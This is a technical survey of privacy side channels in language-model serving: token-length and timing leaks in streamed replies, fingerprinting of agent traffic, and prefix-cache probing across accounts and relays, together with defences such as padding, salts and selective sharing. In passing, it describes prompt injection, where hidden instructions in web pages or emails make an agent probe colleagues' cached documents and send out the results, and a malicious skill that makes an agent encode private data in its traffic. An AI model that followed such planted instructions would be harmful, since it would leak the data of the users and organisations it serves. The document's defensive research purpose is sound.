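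These projections are less certain than they look. The test seems to have included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so "100%" precision probably means that none of them caused a false alarm. A single false alarm would have reduced the projected precision at 50% recall to 10.5%, the figure given for four of the models. If the true rate were one false alarm in 800, a test of this size would have about a 5% chance of finding none. At 20% recall, fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would then be about money laundering. Microsoft also cautions, in its account of the research, that the amount of data limits these estimates. The experiment is good evidence that traffic reveals topics, but much weaker evidence that someone could find one topic in a whole country's traffic.

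The observer must also choose the topic in advance, know which model the victim is using, and collect labelled examples from the same service. An ordinary account is enough to collect the examples, and the traffic itself can reveal the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) told ten small models apart with 97.7% accuracy, though they ran all ten on their own server. Having to choose the topic in advance is a more serious restriction. The other questions in Whisper Leak came from all over Quora, so the test provides little evidence about whether the classifier would confuse money laundering with a related topic such as tax fraud.

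### Padding, grouping and fake packets

Random padding adds a random number of meaningless characters to each message. McDonald said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025) that tokens are usually one to seven characters long and average about 4.5 in English. If the server adds between 0 and 36 characters, with every number equally likely, the padding has a standard deviation of 10.7 characters, which is easily enough to hide the length of a single token.

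However, the noise from random padding averages out over a long answer. Over 400 tokens, the error in the average length shrinks by a factor of √400, or 20, to about half a character. The observer can no longer read individual words but can still tell whether the answer uses mostly long or short ones. Random padding also leaves the number of packets and the gaps between them unchanged. It uses little extra bandwidth, since an average of 18 extra characters would make the 95-byte packet in Cloudflare's example about a fifth larger. Padding every packet to the same size, as Wei and colleagues did to counter leaks from speculative decoding, hides the sizes completely but uses more bandwidth.

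Grouping tokens leaves the observer with only their combined length and fewer gaps. If the model produces r tokens per second and the server sends them in groups of n, the first token of each group waits for

(n − 1) / r seconds,

and the average token waits for half as long. At 50 tokens per second, groups of five delay the first token by 80 milliseconds and the average token by 40. The text on the screen advances every 100 milliseconds instead of every 20, which most people would hardly notice. Groups of 20 delay the first token by 380 milliseconds and make the text advance in visible jumps, 2.5 times per second. A complete final group arrives no later than its last token would have anyway.

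Grouping tokens can save bandwidth if the server wraps each group only once. With 91 bytes of wrapping per message, five average tokens take about 114 bytes sent together and 478 sent separately.

The third defence inserts fake packets, similar in size to real ones, at random intervals, and the user's software discards them. This obscures packet size and timing without delaying any text, but it increases traffic to two to three times its original volume.

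McDonald and Bar Or measured padding on live traffic and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect. The classifiers used sizes and timing together.

| Defence | Score without | Score with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more bandwidth |
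| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Up to 80 ms delay per token at 50 tokens per second |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping worked better in the simulations of most other models, and McDonald and Bar Or conclude that groups of five remove most of the risk. Results from services that already grouped their tokens are less encouraging. The attack still scored 99.1% against Qwen2.5-Plus, which sent 4.4 tokens per message. It scored 83.5% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55, though its projected precision there in the 10,000-to-1 test was below 1%.

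The effect of fake packets also varied widely between models. They reduced the score of a classifier that used only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but on Gemini 1.5 Flash its score rose from 81.0% to 81.7%. Scores for classifiers that used only timing fell by at most eight points.

McDonald and Bar Or think the padded traffic probably no longer poses a practical risk. They may be right, but a score of 92.9% doesn't establish this, since Claude 3 Haiku scored slightly lower with no padding. They did not publish a 10,000-to-1 test on padded traffic, which would be more relevant evidence.

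### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare introduced random padding in March 2024, in an extra field called "p" that existing software ignores. The fix covers the models Cloudflare hosts and its AI Gateway, which relays requests to other providers, so the gateway's customers get padded responses even if the original provider doesn't pad them.

OpenAI now pads streamed API responses by default. Its developer reference page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes a field of random characters called "obfuscation". Developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. OpenAI documents the same option for its Chat Completions interface.

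Microsoft added the same field for its Azure models and verified that it weakened the attack. The company also reports that Mistral added a similar field and that xAI deployed a protection. McDonald and Bar Or date the OpenAI and xAI fixes to August 2025, Mistral's to September and Azure's to October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never answered.

The large companies' own chat websites had stronger protection. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grouped and padded their output so heavily that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. It names Cloudflare as the only provider that claimed to pad API streams, but OpenAI's documentation now says that OpenAI pads them too.

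### Where the protection stops

Padding protects only the connection it travels over. When a company builds a chatbot on a provider's API, the provider sends padded or grouped messages to the company's server. That server unpacks them and streams the text to the user, often one token at a time, so someone watching the user's wireless network can see the token lengths again.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured the difference by training a classifier to recognise which of ten topics a conversation was about. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

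| Service | Lengths the observer can see | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | Each token | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | Groups of one to three tokens | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | Mostly pairs of tokens | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Separate chatbot built on a GPT model | Each token | 92.0% | 89.2% |

Relaying OpenAI's text token by token undid most of the benefit of sending tokens in pairs. Anyone who builds a chatbot on a protected API should therefore also pad or group what they send to users.

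DeepSeek's API grouped tokens badly. It put several tokens into one packet but wrapped each one separately in about 264 bytes, so an observer could work out the number of tokens and their combined length from the packet's size. An 804-byte packet, for example, had to hold three tokens with a total of 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters of text. The number of tokens per packet depended on how many the model had predicted at once, so packet sizes also revealed the kind of pattern that speculative decoding produces.

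Zhang, Wu and colleagues then reconstructed whole conversations. Their attacker first uses the same application as the victim to collect conversations and recordings of their traffic. For each victim, the attacker finds the most similar recordings, has a language model write an answer that fits the observed lengths, and infers a likely question from that answer. The attacker then sends the question to the application and keeps the guess if its traffic matches the victim's more closely than before. By their measures, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. The prompts followed a fixed structure and covered only ten topics in each field, so freely written conversations would probably be much harder to recover.

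Microsoft suggests that users protect themselves by turning streaming off, using a VPN, or avoiding sensitive topics on untrusted networks. Without streaming, an observer learns only the answer's total length and the time it took, but the user of the 50-token-per-second model waits ten seconds before seeing any of those 500 tokens. The total length can still reveal information about the answer. McDonald and Bar Or cite research by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie in which the number of output tokens revealed the target language of a translation.

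### Agents leave larger patterns

An LLM agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. Its traffic pauses while a tool runs and comes in bursts when a file or an image is returned, so an observer can learn a lot without knowing the length of any token. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agents someone was using, and with 94.1% accuracy which of five kinds of activity the agent was performing.

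They then used people's choice of agents to guess their occupation. For simulated users in jobs where LLMs are especially useful, the correct one of 12 occupational groups was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For 49 real participants the figure was 69.1%, but it relied on their self-reported preferences.

Padding would probably help less with teams of agents than with a plain chatbot. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the network traffic of teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task 85% to 86% of the time. Without any information about packet sizes or data volume, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With sizes included but traffic from only one agent, it was right 66.5% to 78% of the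 time.

All the agents ran the same small model on a local server, and the task was always one of the ten in the training data. The classifier's accuracy also depended on how the teams were organised. It fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams without one, or the reverse.

An attacker may be able to make an agent's traffic easier to read. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a skill (an add-on for agents) make the agent's traffic follow a pattern that encodes private information. The attacker has to get the victim to use the skill, so this goes beyond passive observation.

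Companies want to use the same signals to find out which agents their own employees run. *ANT* (2026) provides a collection of recorded agent traffic for this purpose. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the company needs a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer that doesn't identify the user. A hostile observer has the same difficulties, except that someone watching a home connection already knows whose it is.

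To hide an agent's pauses and bursts completely, a service would have to send packets of equal size on a fixed schedule, like the one Carlini and Nasr proposed for single tokens. With one 95-byte packet every 80 milliseconds, filling a minute of silence takes only about 71 kilobytes. But that schedule carries only about 1.2 kilobytes per second, so a one-megabyte image would take 14 minutes to arrive. A faster schedule would deliver the image sooner but send proportionally more empty traffic during every pause.

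## Separating caches by account, user or request

The most direct defence against a co-tenant attacker is to stop customers from reusing one another's cached text. Without shared cache hits, there is no time saving for the attacker to detect, either in their own request or in the requests queued behind it.

### How a cache salt works

When a request carries a cache salt, vLLM includes it in the label of the prompt's first 16-token block:

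label of block 1 = hash(salt, tokens of block 1).

Each later label depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes every label in the prompt. If two customers send the same 1,000-token prompt with different salts, they share none of its 62 full blocks. Each customer's first request is a cache miss, and later ones reuse that customer's own copy.

According to Sun and Xiao's *Where the Savings Go*, if every account has its own salt, other accounts observe the same thing whether a victim sends a secret text or an unrelated text of the same length, so their advantage is zero. This guarantee holds only if the attacker isn't using the victim's account, the victim's answers have a fixed length, and the content of those answers doesn't affect the length, settings or timing of the victim's later requests. Without the last two conditions, the secret could change how much work the victim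 sends to the server, and other customers might notice the load. The guarantee also assumes that a step's duration doesn't depend on the words in it, which isn't true of mixture-of-experts models.

vLLM doesn't work out which requests belong to which tenant, so the software in front of it has to supply the salt with every request. The blogger obormot (2026), in *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, recommends computing it from the tenant's identity and a secret key held by the server, with a keyed hash (HMAC) that nobody can reproduce without the key. A company's name would be a poor salt, because an attacker who could set their own salt would only have to guess the name to join that company's cache.

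The salt that vLLM added in version 0.9.0, after the May 2025 advisory, is optional, so upgrading alone doesn't separate customers' caches. In April 2026, obormot tested the later version 0.19.1 without salts, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Probing once with each of five candidate prompts was enough to identify the 619-token prompt that another client had sent. The right candidate took 76 milliseconds and the others took 133 to 136.

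### The audit of 17 commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that several large providers were sharing caches between customers. The audit compares response times for prompts that should be cache hits with those for prompts that should be misses. To find out how widely a provider shares its cache, the auditor sends the original prompt from one account and the probe from another.

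The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. Its statistic is

D is the largest difference, over all times t, between the share of cache hits faster than t and the share of cache misses faster than t.

This is also the advantage that an attacker using the best single cut-off time would have on those measurements. Gu and colleagues reported a difference only if the probability of one that large arising by chance was below 10⁻⁸. With n measurements in each set, that probability is roughly 2e^(−nD²), so with 250 in each, D must be at least about 0.28. The audit was therefore very unlikely to raise a false alarm, but it could miss a weaker leak that an attacker could still use.

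Of the 17 commercial APIs tested, seven shared their caches between users, including OpenAI's. Providers then restricted sharing to a single account, according to Sun and Xiao's *Isonomy*. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly in November and December 2025 and detected no sharing between accounts. The timing result for Groq was less clear than the other two. Its p-value of 0.008 was far above the 10⁻⁸ threshold, but a value that low would be unusual if there were no difference. However, Groq's API also reports how many tokens came from the cache, and it reported none across accounts.

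### Where providers draw the boundary

The table shows the boundaries in the providers' documentation, as reported by Sun and Xiao, by Fahey, and by Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *KeyPooling*. *KeyPooling*'s copies of the documentation date from August 2026.

| Service | Requests that can share a cache | Options for finer separation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Same organisation | Another organisation, which OpenAI creates only on request |
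| Anthropic's own API | Same workspace | Up to 100 workspaces per organisation |
| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Same organisation | Another organisation |
| Google's Gemini API | Same project | Another project |
| Fireworks | Same organisation | A setting that can isolate even a single request |

OpenAI also lets customers attach a cache key to a request to influence which server handles it. Giving each user a different key makes cache sharing less likely, but OpenAI doesn't offer the key as a security boundary, and Fahey points out that requests with different keys can still reach the same server.

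The retention period determines how long an attacker has to send a probe. The range of five minutes to 24 hours given earlier comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. Google has both an automatic cache and an explicit one, in which the customer stores a text, chooses how long to keep it and pays for the storage.

### When one account holds people who don't trust each other

Separating accounts does nothing against an attacker inside the victim's account. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao sent probes for 7,168-token texts to a server that isolated accounts. The timing of probes from another account showed nothing beyond measurement noise, but the timing of probes from the victim's account leaked about as much as it did without isolation. The attacker didn't need the timing, because the usage report showed cached tokens for 1,666 of the 1,701 probes whose text was in the cache.

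An attacker can send requests through a victim's account in several ways. Someone who steals an API key can spend the owner's money and, if the account's requests share a cache, can also test guesses about what the owner has been sending. If an application sends all its users' requests under one key, any user can test guesses about the others' requests in the same way, without stealing a key.

Agents create the same problem within a single company. An agent sends requests that nobody reviews, and it may read web pages or emails containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Those instructions could make it probe for documents that colleagues have used under the same key, then send the results out over the network. The agent can do this with permission to use the model, even if it has no permission to open the documents.

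### Relays that merge their customers

A relay, or gateway, gives customers access to models from many providers and forwards their requests under its own credentials. The provider therefore treats the requests as coming from one organisation and lets them all share a cache. OpenRouter, one of the largest relays, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens per month.

Fahey tested whether OpenRouter's customers could detect each other's prompts. One account sent 4,096 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 3,891. With Groq's model, the provider's usage reports showed a cache hit every time. With Fireworks, which didn't report cache use in this test, the timing difference had a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, equivalent to an advantage of about 0.37. With OpenAI, only 4.8% of the probes were hits, below the 50% that Fahey's detection rule required, but those hits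 still suggest sharing because thousands of random letters wouldn't match by accident. The sharing disappeared for all three providers when each customer supplied their own provider key through OpenRouter.

The Groq result also shows why hiding response times may not be enough to conceal a cache hit. Timing alone didn't pass the audit's threshold, but the reported token count revealed the hit directly. A provider that wants to hide hits must therefore also keep them out of usage reports and bills.

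Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025, but Sun, Cai and colleagues still found it in the summer of 2026. They selected the 28 closed chat models that ranked highest on OpenRouter in one week and tried to read one account's cached text from another account. They succeeded for 12 models, which received 33.7% of the tokens sent to the 28. One model gave a negative result, 11 were inconclusive and four were not tested. Each positive result came from a single pair of accounts, so the figures show that the problem is common among popular models but don't measure the share of requests it affects.

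Their test uses four requests and the provider's count of cached tokens. Alice sends a new random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends a different one. If the counts are 0, 1408, 1408 and 0, Bob has read Alice's cache. The hit on Alice's repeat shows that the cache is working, and the miss on Bob's last request shows that the provider doesn't report hits for every request.

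They also ran five open-source gateways that companies can install themselves: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none of them chose a provider credential based on the customer. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways exposed one customer's cached text to the other, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Adding more credentials can make the exposure worse, because three of the gateways pick a credential afresh for every request, so one customer's text gradually spreads to every credential's cache.

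A gateway can also separate customers' caches on one route but not on another. In a single version of Sub2API, the connection to Grok gave each customer a separate cache, but the general connection for OpenAI-style services passed on a key that customers could share. When one relay forwards requests to another, the second can also overwrite the first one's customer identifiers. Testing one model or route therefore doesn't show that the whole gateway separates customers.

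CacheTracer, a method that Ji, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses prefix-cache leaks to find hidden dependencies between resellers. If text sent through one reseller produces a cache hit at another, the two probably depend on the same provider account.

### From recognising a text to reading it

Providers usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, which was 256 or 1,024 tokens on the routes that Sun, Cai and colleagues observed. This minimum doesn't protect short private messages to coding agents, because the agents put long public instructions before the user's request. An attacker can copy the instructions to reach the minimum and then guess what follows. In 17 sets of instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, the part an attacker could reproduce was between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens long.

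On one relay, Sun, Cai and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted in another account. The relay reported the exact number of cached tokens, so the right word gave a count one higher than the wrong words did. Each word was one of four known options, giving 65,536 possible sequences, and the attack took 128 requests. They calculate that with 2,048 options per word and the same checks, the whole procedure would take 98,370 requests. They found no stable way to extract arbitrary text. Other routes reported cached tokens only in blocks of 128, or sent some probes to a server without the victim's text.

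### How a relay can separate its customers

The safest option for a relay is to give every customer a separate organisation, workspace or project at the provider, but the provider may not allow enough of them. Anthropic's limit is 100 workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers has to put some customers in the same workspace. If ten million users were spread evenly over 100 workspaces, 100,000 people would share each cache.

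The alternative is to derive a salt from each customer's login and pass it all the way to the provider's cache. With a 128-bit HMAC, the probability that any two of N customers receive the same value is at most about

N² / 2¹²⁹,

or 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵ for ten million customers. Forgery and lost salts are much more realistic problems than collisions. The relay has to replace any value the customer supplies, and it must keep the salt when a request fails and goes to another provider.

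Sun, Cai and colleagues tried this with NewAPI and OpenAI, using OpenAI's cache key as the salt. Without the salt, the second customer hit the first one's cache in all three trials. Adding it prevented such hits in all three trials and still let the first customer reuse their own text. However, OpenAI doesn't promise that the key separates caches, so a change in its routing could undo the protection. Sun, Cai and colleagues found no provider that offered relays a guaranteed salt on the routes they tested. Providers could offer one without giving every relay customer their own organisation, since vLLM and SGLang already support salts.

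### A second cache that ignores the salt

A company that runs its own models can set every salt correctly and still leak, as Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*. Large deployments often add a store outside the GPUs so that every instance can reuse text that another has processed. If an instance doesn't find a prompt in its own cache, software called a connector looks in the shared store.

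Song, Cao and colleagues examined the code of three vLLM connectors: LMCache, the built-in file store and Mooncake. All three compute their own labels from the tokens, and some also include details of the model, but none includes the salt. A request with the wrong salt therefore misses in vLLM's own cache but hits in the shared store. The attacker no longer needs to reach the victim's instance, which was one of the main obstacles described earlier. In their experiments, an attacker on another instance used only TTFT to identify the victim's prompt from a set of candidates with 93% accuracy.

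The missing information causes errors even without an attacker. Companies often run several fine-tuned versions of one model, and the connectors didn't record which version produced the stored keys and values. When one version read keys and values stored by another, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64.

Adding the salt to the store's labels fixes the leak, but vLLM has to do this both when it looks up text and when it saves it. The scheduler, which handles lookups, has the salt, but the worker that saves the text may not. If only the scheduler uses the salt, the labels never match and the store stops being useful. Song, Cao and colleagues passed the salt to both parts and found that the latency of a hit changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the variation between runs.

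### What separation costs

The cost of separation depends on how much customers reuse each other's text instead of their own. When prefill limits a server, its throughput is inversely proportional to the share of prompt tokens it has to compute. If a share H comes from the cache with full sharing and a smaller share h comes from it with separation, then

throughput with separation / throughput with full sharing ≈ (1 − H) / (1 − h).

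Sun and Xiao's measurements in *Isonomy* closely match this. They ran two artificial workloads on servers that only did prefill. In one, 59% of requests continued an existing conversation, and 20% were questions about a document that other accounts also used. The other had more questions about shared documents and fewer continued conversations. The last two columns give throughput relative to full sharing.

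| Workload | Separation | Cached with full sharing | Cached with separation | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conversations | By account | 61.8% | 59.7% | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| More shared documents | By account | 56.8% | 46.1% | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| Mostly conversations | By request | 61.8% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.381 |
| More shared documents | By request | 56.8% | 0% | 0.432 | 0.434 |

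Separating caches by account reduces throughput by about 5% in the first workload and 20% in the second. Separating them by request reduces it by around 60% in both, because the server has to reprocess the whole conversation each time the user sends a message.

A separate salt for each conversation would reduce throughput much less than one for each request. In the first workload, 89% of the reusable tokens came from the same conversation. If the same share of the cached tokens did, the cache would still supply about 55% of all prompt tokens, and the formula gives a throughput of about 0.85. An application with many users and similar traffic could therefore isolate every conversation and lose about ten percentage points more throughput than it would by isolating accounts.

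Yan and Zhang report a larger slowdown from isolation. In their tests, it raised the median TTFT of harmless requests by roughly 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. Their own defence, which keeps the shared cache and delays some responses, had up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolation, which puts isolation at about 0.63 times the defence's throughput at that extreme. This is compatible with the 0.945 because their tests depended on different users sharing prefixes, and isolation prevented that reuse.

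Delay can also grow much faster than the amount of work. In the second workload, separating accounts requires about 25% more prefill, so a server that was busy 75% of the time would be busy about 94% of the time. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to

u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of time the server is busy. This rises from 3 to about 14. Yan and Zhang saw the same tendency on smaller models, where isolation multiplied the median TTFT several times over as load increased. By contrast, in Sun and Xiao's conversation workload, separating accounts added only 0.01 to 0.15 seconds to the 90th-percentile TTFT, while turning off all reuse added 1.2 to 3.8 seconds.

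Separate copies also take up memory. The L40S servers in *Isonomy* could cache 147,200 tokens. A single shared copy of a 4,000-token set of agent instructions would occupy less than 3% of that, but separate copies for 36 customers would nearly fill the cache before it held any of their conversations. The engine would then have to discard text sooner, so customers would also reuse less of their own text.

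Separating caches raises a relay's bill from the provider, because cached tokens are cheaper. Sun, Cai and colleagues estimated the increase by combining 5,713 real chat requests with long agent instructions. They assumed that reading a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price and storing one costs 1.25 times that price. Separating all customers made the input 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive, probably partly because the conversations averaged fewer than two requests each, so customers had little chance to reuse their own copy of the instructions. When customers shared the public instructions and only the text after them was kept separate, the increase was 1.7% to 2.5%.

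## Sharing only some cached text

Separate caches also stop customers from sharing cached text that doesn't need to be secret, such as the public instructions of a coding agent. The amount of reuse lost varies widely. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured reuse between different users at 9%, 25% and 63% in three collections of prompts. Several designs therefore share harmless text and isolate the rest. SafeKV and CachePrune choose what to share by its content, KVGov by its position in the prompt, and CacheSolidarity by who has used it before.

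### SafeKV: private until checked

In Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, every new block starts out private to the user who created it. Another user's request can't match a private block or anything after it. Detectors scan the text in the background, so they don't delay requests, and the server shares a block with everyone once they have cleared it.

Detection has up to three stages. Pattern rules first look for email addresses, ID numbers and any keywords the operator has listed. The rules take about 0.1 milliseconds but caught only 37% to 39% of the sensitive text in tests. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, then checks the text that the rules did not flag. It takes 113 to 125 milliseconds and was about 97% accurate on short prompts. If its confidence is low, the large model that answers customers' requests checks the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests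 reach this stage.

Chu and colleagues first tried models trained specifically to find personal details. One of them, Piiranha, has a reported accuracy of 99.4%, but it found only 33.4% of the details in a test with 16 kinds of detail it had not been trained on. The general-purpose small model handled unfamiliar formats better, but its accuracy dropped sharply when a detail was sensitive only in context. On longer prompts of this kind, it was about 50% accurate, while DeepSeek-R1, used as the third stage, stayed above 90%.

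SafeKV is faster than per-user isolation when users have text to share. In long conversations on DeepSeek-R1, TTFT was 2.18 times as long with isolation as with full sharing, and 1.34 times as long with SafeKV. On a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 1.50 and 1.12. Across the workloads, SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of isolation. With short single requests there was hardly any difference, and when all users had the same 8,192-token system prompt, sharing only that prompt was slightly faster than SafeKV.

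Pennas and colleagues got less favourable results when they rebuilt SafeKV from its description to compare it with their own system, CacheSolidarity. On a single A100, the small detector shared the GPU with a 13-billion-parameter model and took 2.6 seconds on average. The server sometimes discarded a popular text before the detector cleared it, so nobody could reuse it. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a separate GPU for the detector, SafeKV came close to CacheSolidarity. An operator who wants SafeKV's speed therefore has to budget for hardware to run its detectors.

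### What a wrong label costs

A detector can make two kinds of error. If it misses something sensitive, the text goes into the shared cache and any customer can test for it. Chu and colleagues write the probability of this as

P(leak) = α₁ × α₂ × α₃,

where each α is the share of sensitive blocks reaching a stage that the stage fails to recognise. Treating the accuracies above as detection rates, the rules miss about 62% and the small model misses 3% of those, which leaves 1.9%. If sensitivity depends on context and the small model misses half, 31% remains.

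The third stage checks only the blocks that the small model classifies with low confidence. When the small model is wrong with high confidence, the block becomes shareable without a further check, so α₃ is effectively 1 for that block. A third stage that catches 90% would reduce the 31% to about 3% only if it checked all of those cases.

In Pennas and colleagues' tests, their version of SafeKV failed to protect about 3% of prompts. The misses included "I work in the only bakery in the city", "I pick up insulin weekly" and an email address spelled out in words. Small error rates add up over a conversation. If a detector has a 3% chance of missing each private detail, independently of the others, a conversation with ten such details has a 26% chance of exposing at least one.

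SafeKV has a safeguard for such misses. It monitors the ratio of distinct users to cache hits for each block and makes a block private again if the pattern looks like probing. In a test, this reduced the attacker's AUC to about 0.5, no better than guessing. However, Chu and colleagues describe two opposite triggers in different passages. The first makes a block private when many accounts suddenly use a text that previously had one user, and the second when a few accounts produce many hits. The test used the second trigger. It would catch a hundred probes from one account, which give a ratio of 0.01, but miss single probes from a hundred accounts, which give a ratio of 1. The first trigger would catch those but might also isolate a public document on the day it becomes popular. Neither trigger can take effect before the first hit, from which the attacker can already learn that the text was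 cached.

The other kind of error, a false alarm, slows responses. In a prefix cache, it prevents customers from sharing the marked words and everything after them, because a match on later text would confirm the marked words. For example, if a detector wrongly marks token 100 of a 1,000-token public document and the cache uses 16-token blocks, customers can share only the first 96 tokens.

### CachePrune: cutting out the private words

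*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this loss by storing the text between private words as separate segments. The server can then reuse a segment wherever it occurs in a later prompt, much as LMCache and CacheBlend reuse document fragments. In the example above, the 99 tokens before the false alarm can't be reused, because CachePrune ignores segments shorter than 128 tokens, but the 900 tokens after it can.

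A segment's stored keys and values depend on the text that originally preceded it. CachePrune therefore selects segments whose tokens attend mostly to one another, and recomputes the quarter of tokens that depend most on the preceding text. It would avoid recomputing at most 675 of the 900 tokens. Finding matching segments for a 10,000-token prompt takes 8.3 milliseconds. Detecting private words takes up to 8 seconds at the strictest setting, but this happens after the user has received the answer.

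The operator can treat as private only text that matches patterns users define, only text that a classifier flags, or everything the user wrote. Under the last policy, customers share only cached system prompts and material such as retrieved documents.

The table compares CachePrune with a server that reuses nothing between requests. Both run a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Answer quality measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

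| Task | Tokens reused | TTFT without reuse | TTFT with CachePrune | Quality without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on scientific papers | 82.9% | 797 ms | 273 ms | 0.30, 0.28 |
| Questions on stories | 56.5% | 1,675 ms | 705 ms | 0.25, 0.23 |
| Meeting summaries | 94.6% | 1,554 ms | 342 ms | 0.24, 0.24 |

These speed-ups of up to 4.5 times are close to a best case. Before each request, Wu and colleagues sent a copy in which only the private words differed, so nearly everything else was already cached. The comparison server also didn't let users reuse their own text, although account separation allows this. In three collections of real conversations, with the privacy filter off, CachePrune matched 31% to 50% of tokens, while methods that use fixed 128-token chunks matched 3% to 25%. CachePrune's TTFT was 15% to 20% lower than the best of those methods achieved.

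In the security test, an attacker with unlimited probes recovered none of the marked words directly. This follows from the set-up, because the same detector, Presidio, decided both what to protect and what counted as a secret. When Wu and colleagues added random errors to the labels, the details that the labels missed became recoverable. They also had a language model guess the marked words from the surrounding text. It guessed 2.2% exactly and gave a different wording with the same meaning for 6.4%. False alarms lowered the recovery rate by leaving less text to guess from, so a cautious detector reduces speed somewhat but also protects against inference.

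The larger problem is that text nobody marked as private can still be sensitive. CachePrune reused almost 95% of the tokens in the meeting summaries. A detector for personal details would keep a participant's name out of the shared cache but leave the discussion in it, and a company might care much more about keeping the discussion secret. Even the policy that hides everything the user wrote still shares retrieved documents, which are chosen based on the user's private question. This leaves users open to Sun and Xiao's attack on a retrieval application, described earlier.

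### KVGov: sharing the template and salting the rest

Many applications put each user's details into a fixed template. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, proposes to share the template and isolate everything from the point where prompts start to differ. If this happens in block k, the server adds the user's salt there instead of in the first block:

label of block k = hash(salt, label of block k − 1, tokens of block k).

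Blocks before the salt have the same labels for every user, while the labels of later blocks depend on the salt, so those blocks stay private to one user. If the application can mark where its template ends, no classifier has to run on every request.

Addagada estimates that this keeps about 93% of the time saved by full sharing for a 2,119-token prompt with a 2,000-token template. On an A100, such a prompt took 149.6 milliseconds uncached and 32.8 milliseconds fully cached, and salting after the template would take about 41.2 milliseconds. With a 1,500-token template, the estimated share falls to 63%. Addagada extrapolated these estimates from the two measured times and did not run the scheme. vLLM always adds its existing salt at the first block, so an operator would have to modify the engine to add it after the template.

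Addagada argues that salting the template as well would not deprive an attacker of any information, because every user of the application produces the same hits on it. This is true if the attacker wants to tell users apart, but a hit still shows that somebody used the template recently, and the template itself can be secret. Addagada also notes that system prompts often contain proprietary rules and that recovering them is theft. A company with a confidential system prompt should therefore salt it too, which loses few cache hits if only the company's own users share the prompt.

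The boundary must also come before the first private field, even if much of the text after that field is standard. Suppose a bank's template reads "Show transactions for account" followed by the account number. An attacker who knows the template can check in a single request whether a particular account number is in the cache. Adding the salt one block too late would protect the rest of the prompt but leave the account number exposed.

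### Requiring a longer match

Song and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, sharing a match only if it covers at least K tokens. The scheduler must follow it too, or it would reveal shorter matches by moving those requests forward in the queue. In their simulation, described earlier, raising K from one to four nearly halved the share of tokens the attacker recovered, because the attacker had to guess several at once.

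A longer minimum gives much less protection to prompts with a known structure. Addagada points out that an eight-digit account number in a known template has only 100 million possible values, whatever the block size, and that an attacker can still confirm a suspected number with one request.

Longer texts are exposed in the same way. Song and colleagues built a document summariser that sent all its users' files to DeepSeek under one account. An attacker with a list of 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens probed each one once to find out whether the victim had uploaded it. The attack was 89% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Requiring a minimum match of 1,000 tokens would have made no difference, because the documents were all much longer than that.

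### CacheSolidarity: one shared path, then a stop

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, restricts sharing without examining the text. It records who created each cached block and flags the block when another user reuses it. A user who reaches a flagged block can reuse the next one only if they created it.

In this example, each piece of text fills one block. User 1 has sent "You are a bank's assistant", "Write to the customer", "Anna Berg" and "about her overdue loan".

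| Next request | What the server reuses | What happens to the cache |
|---|---|---|
| User 2 sends the first two pieces, then "Peter Holm" | The first two blocks | The second block gets a flag; User 2 owns the "Peter Holm" block |
| User 1 sends the original prompt again with a new question | All four blocks | No change |
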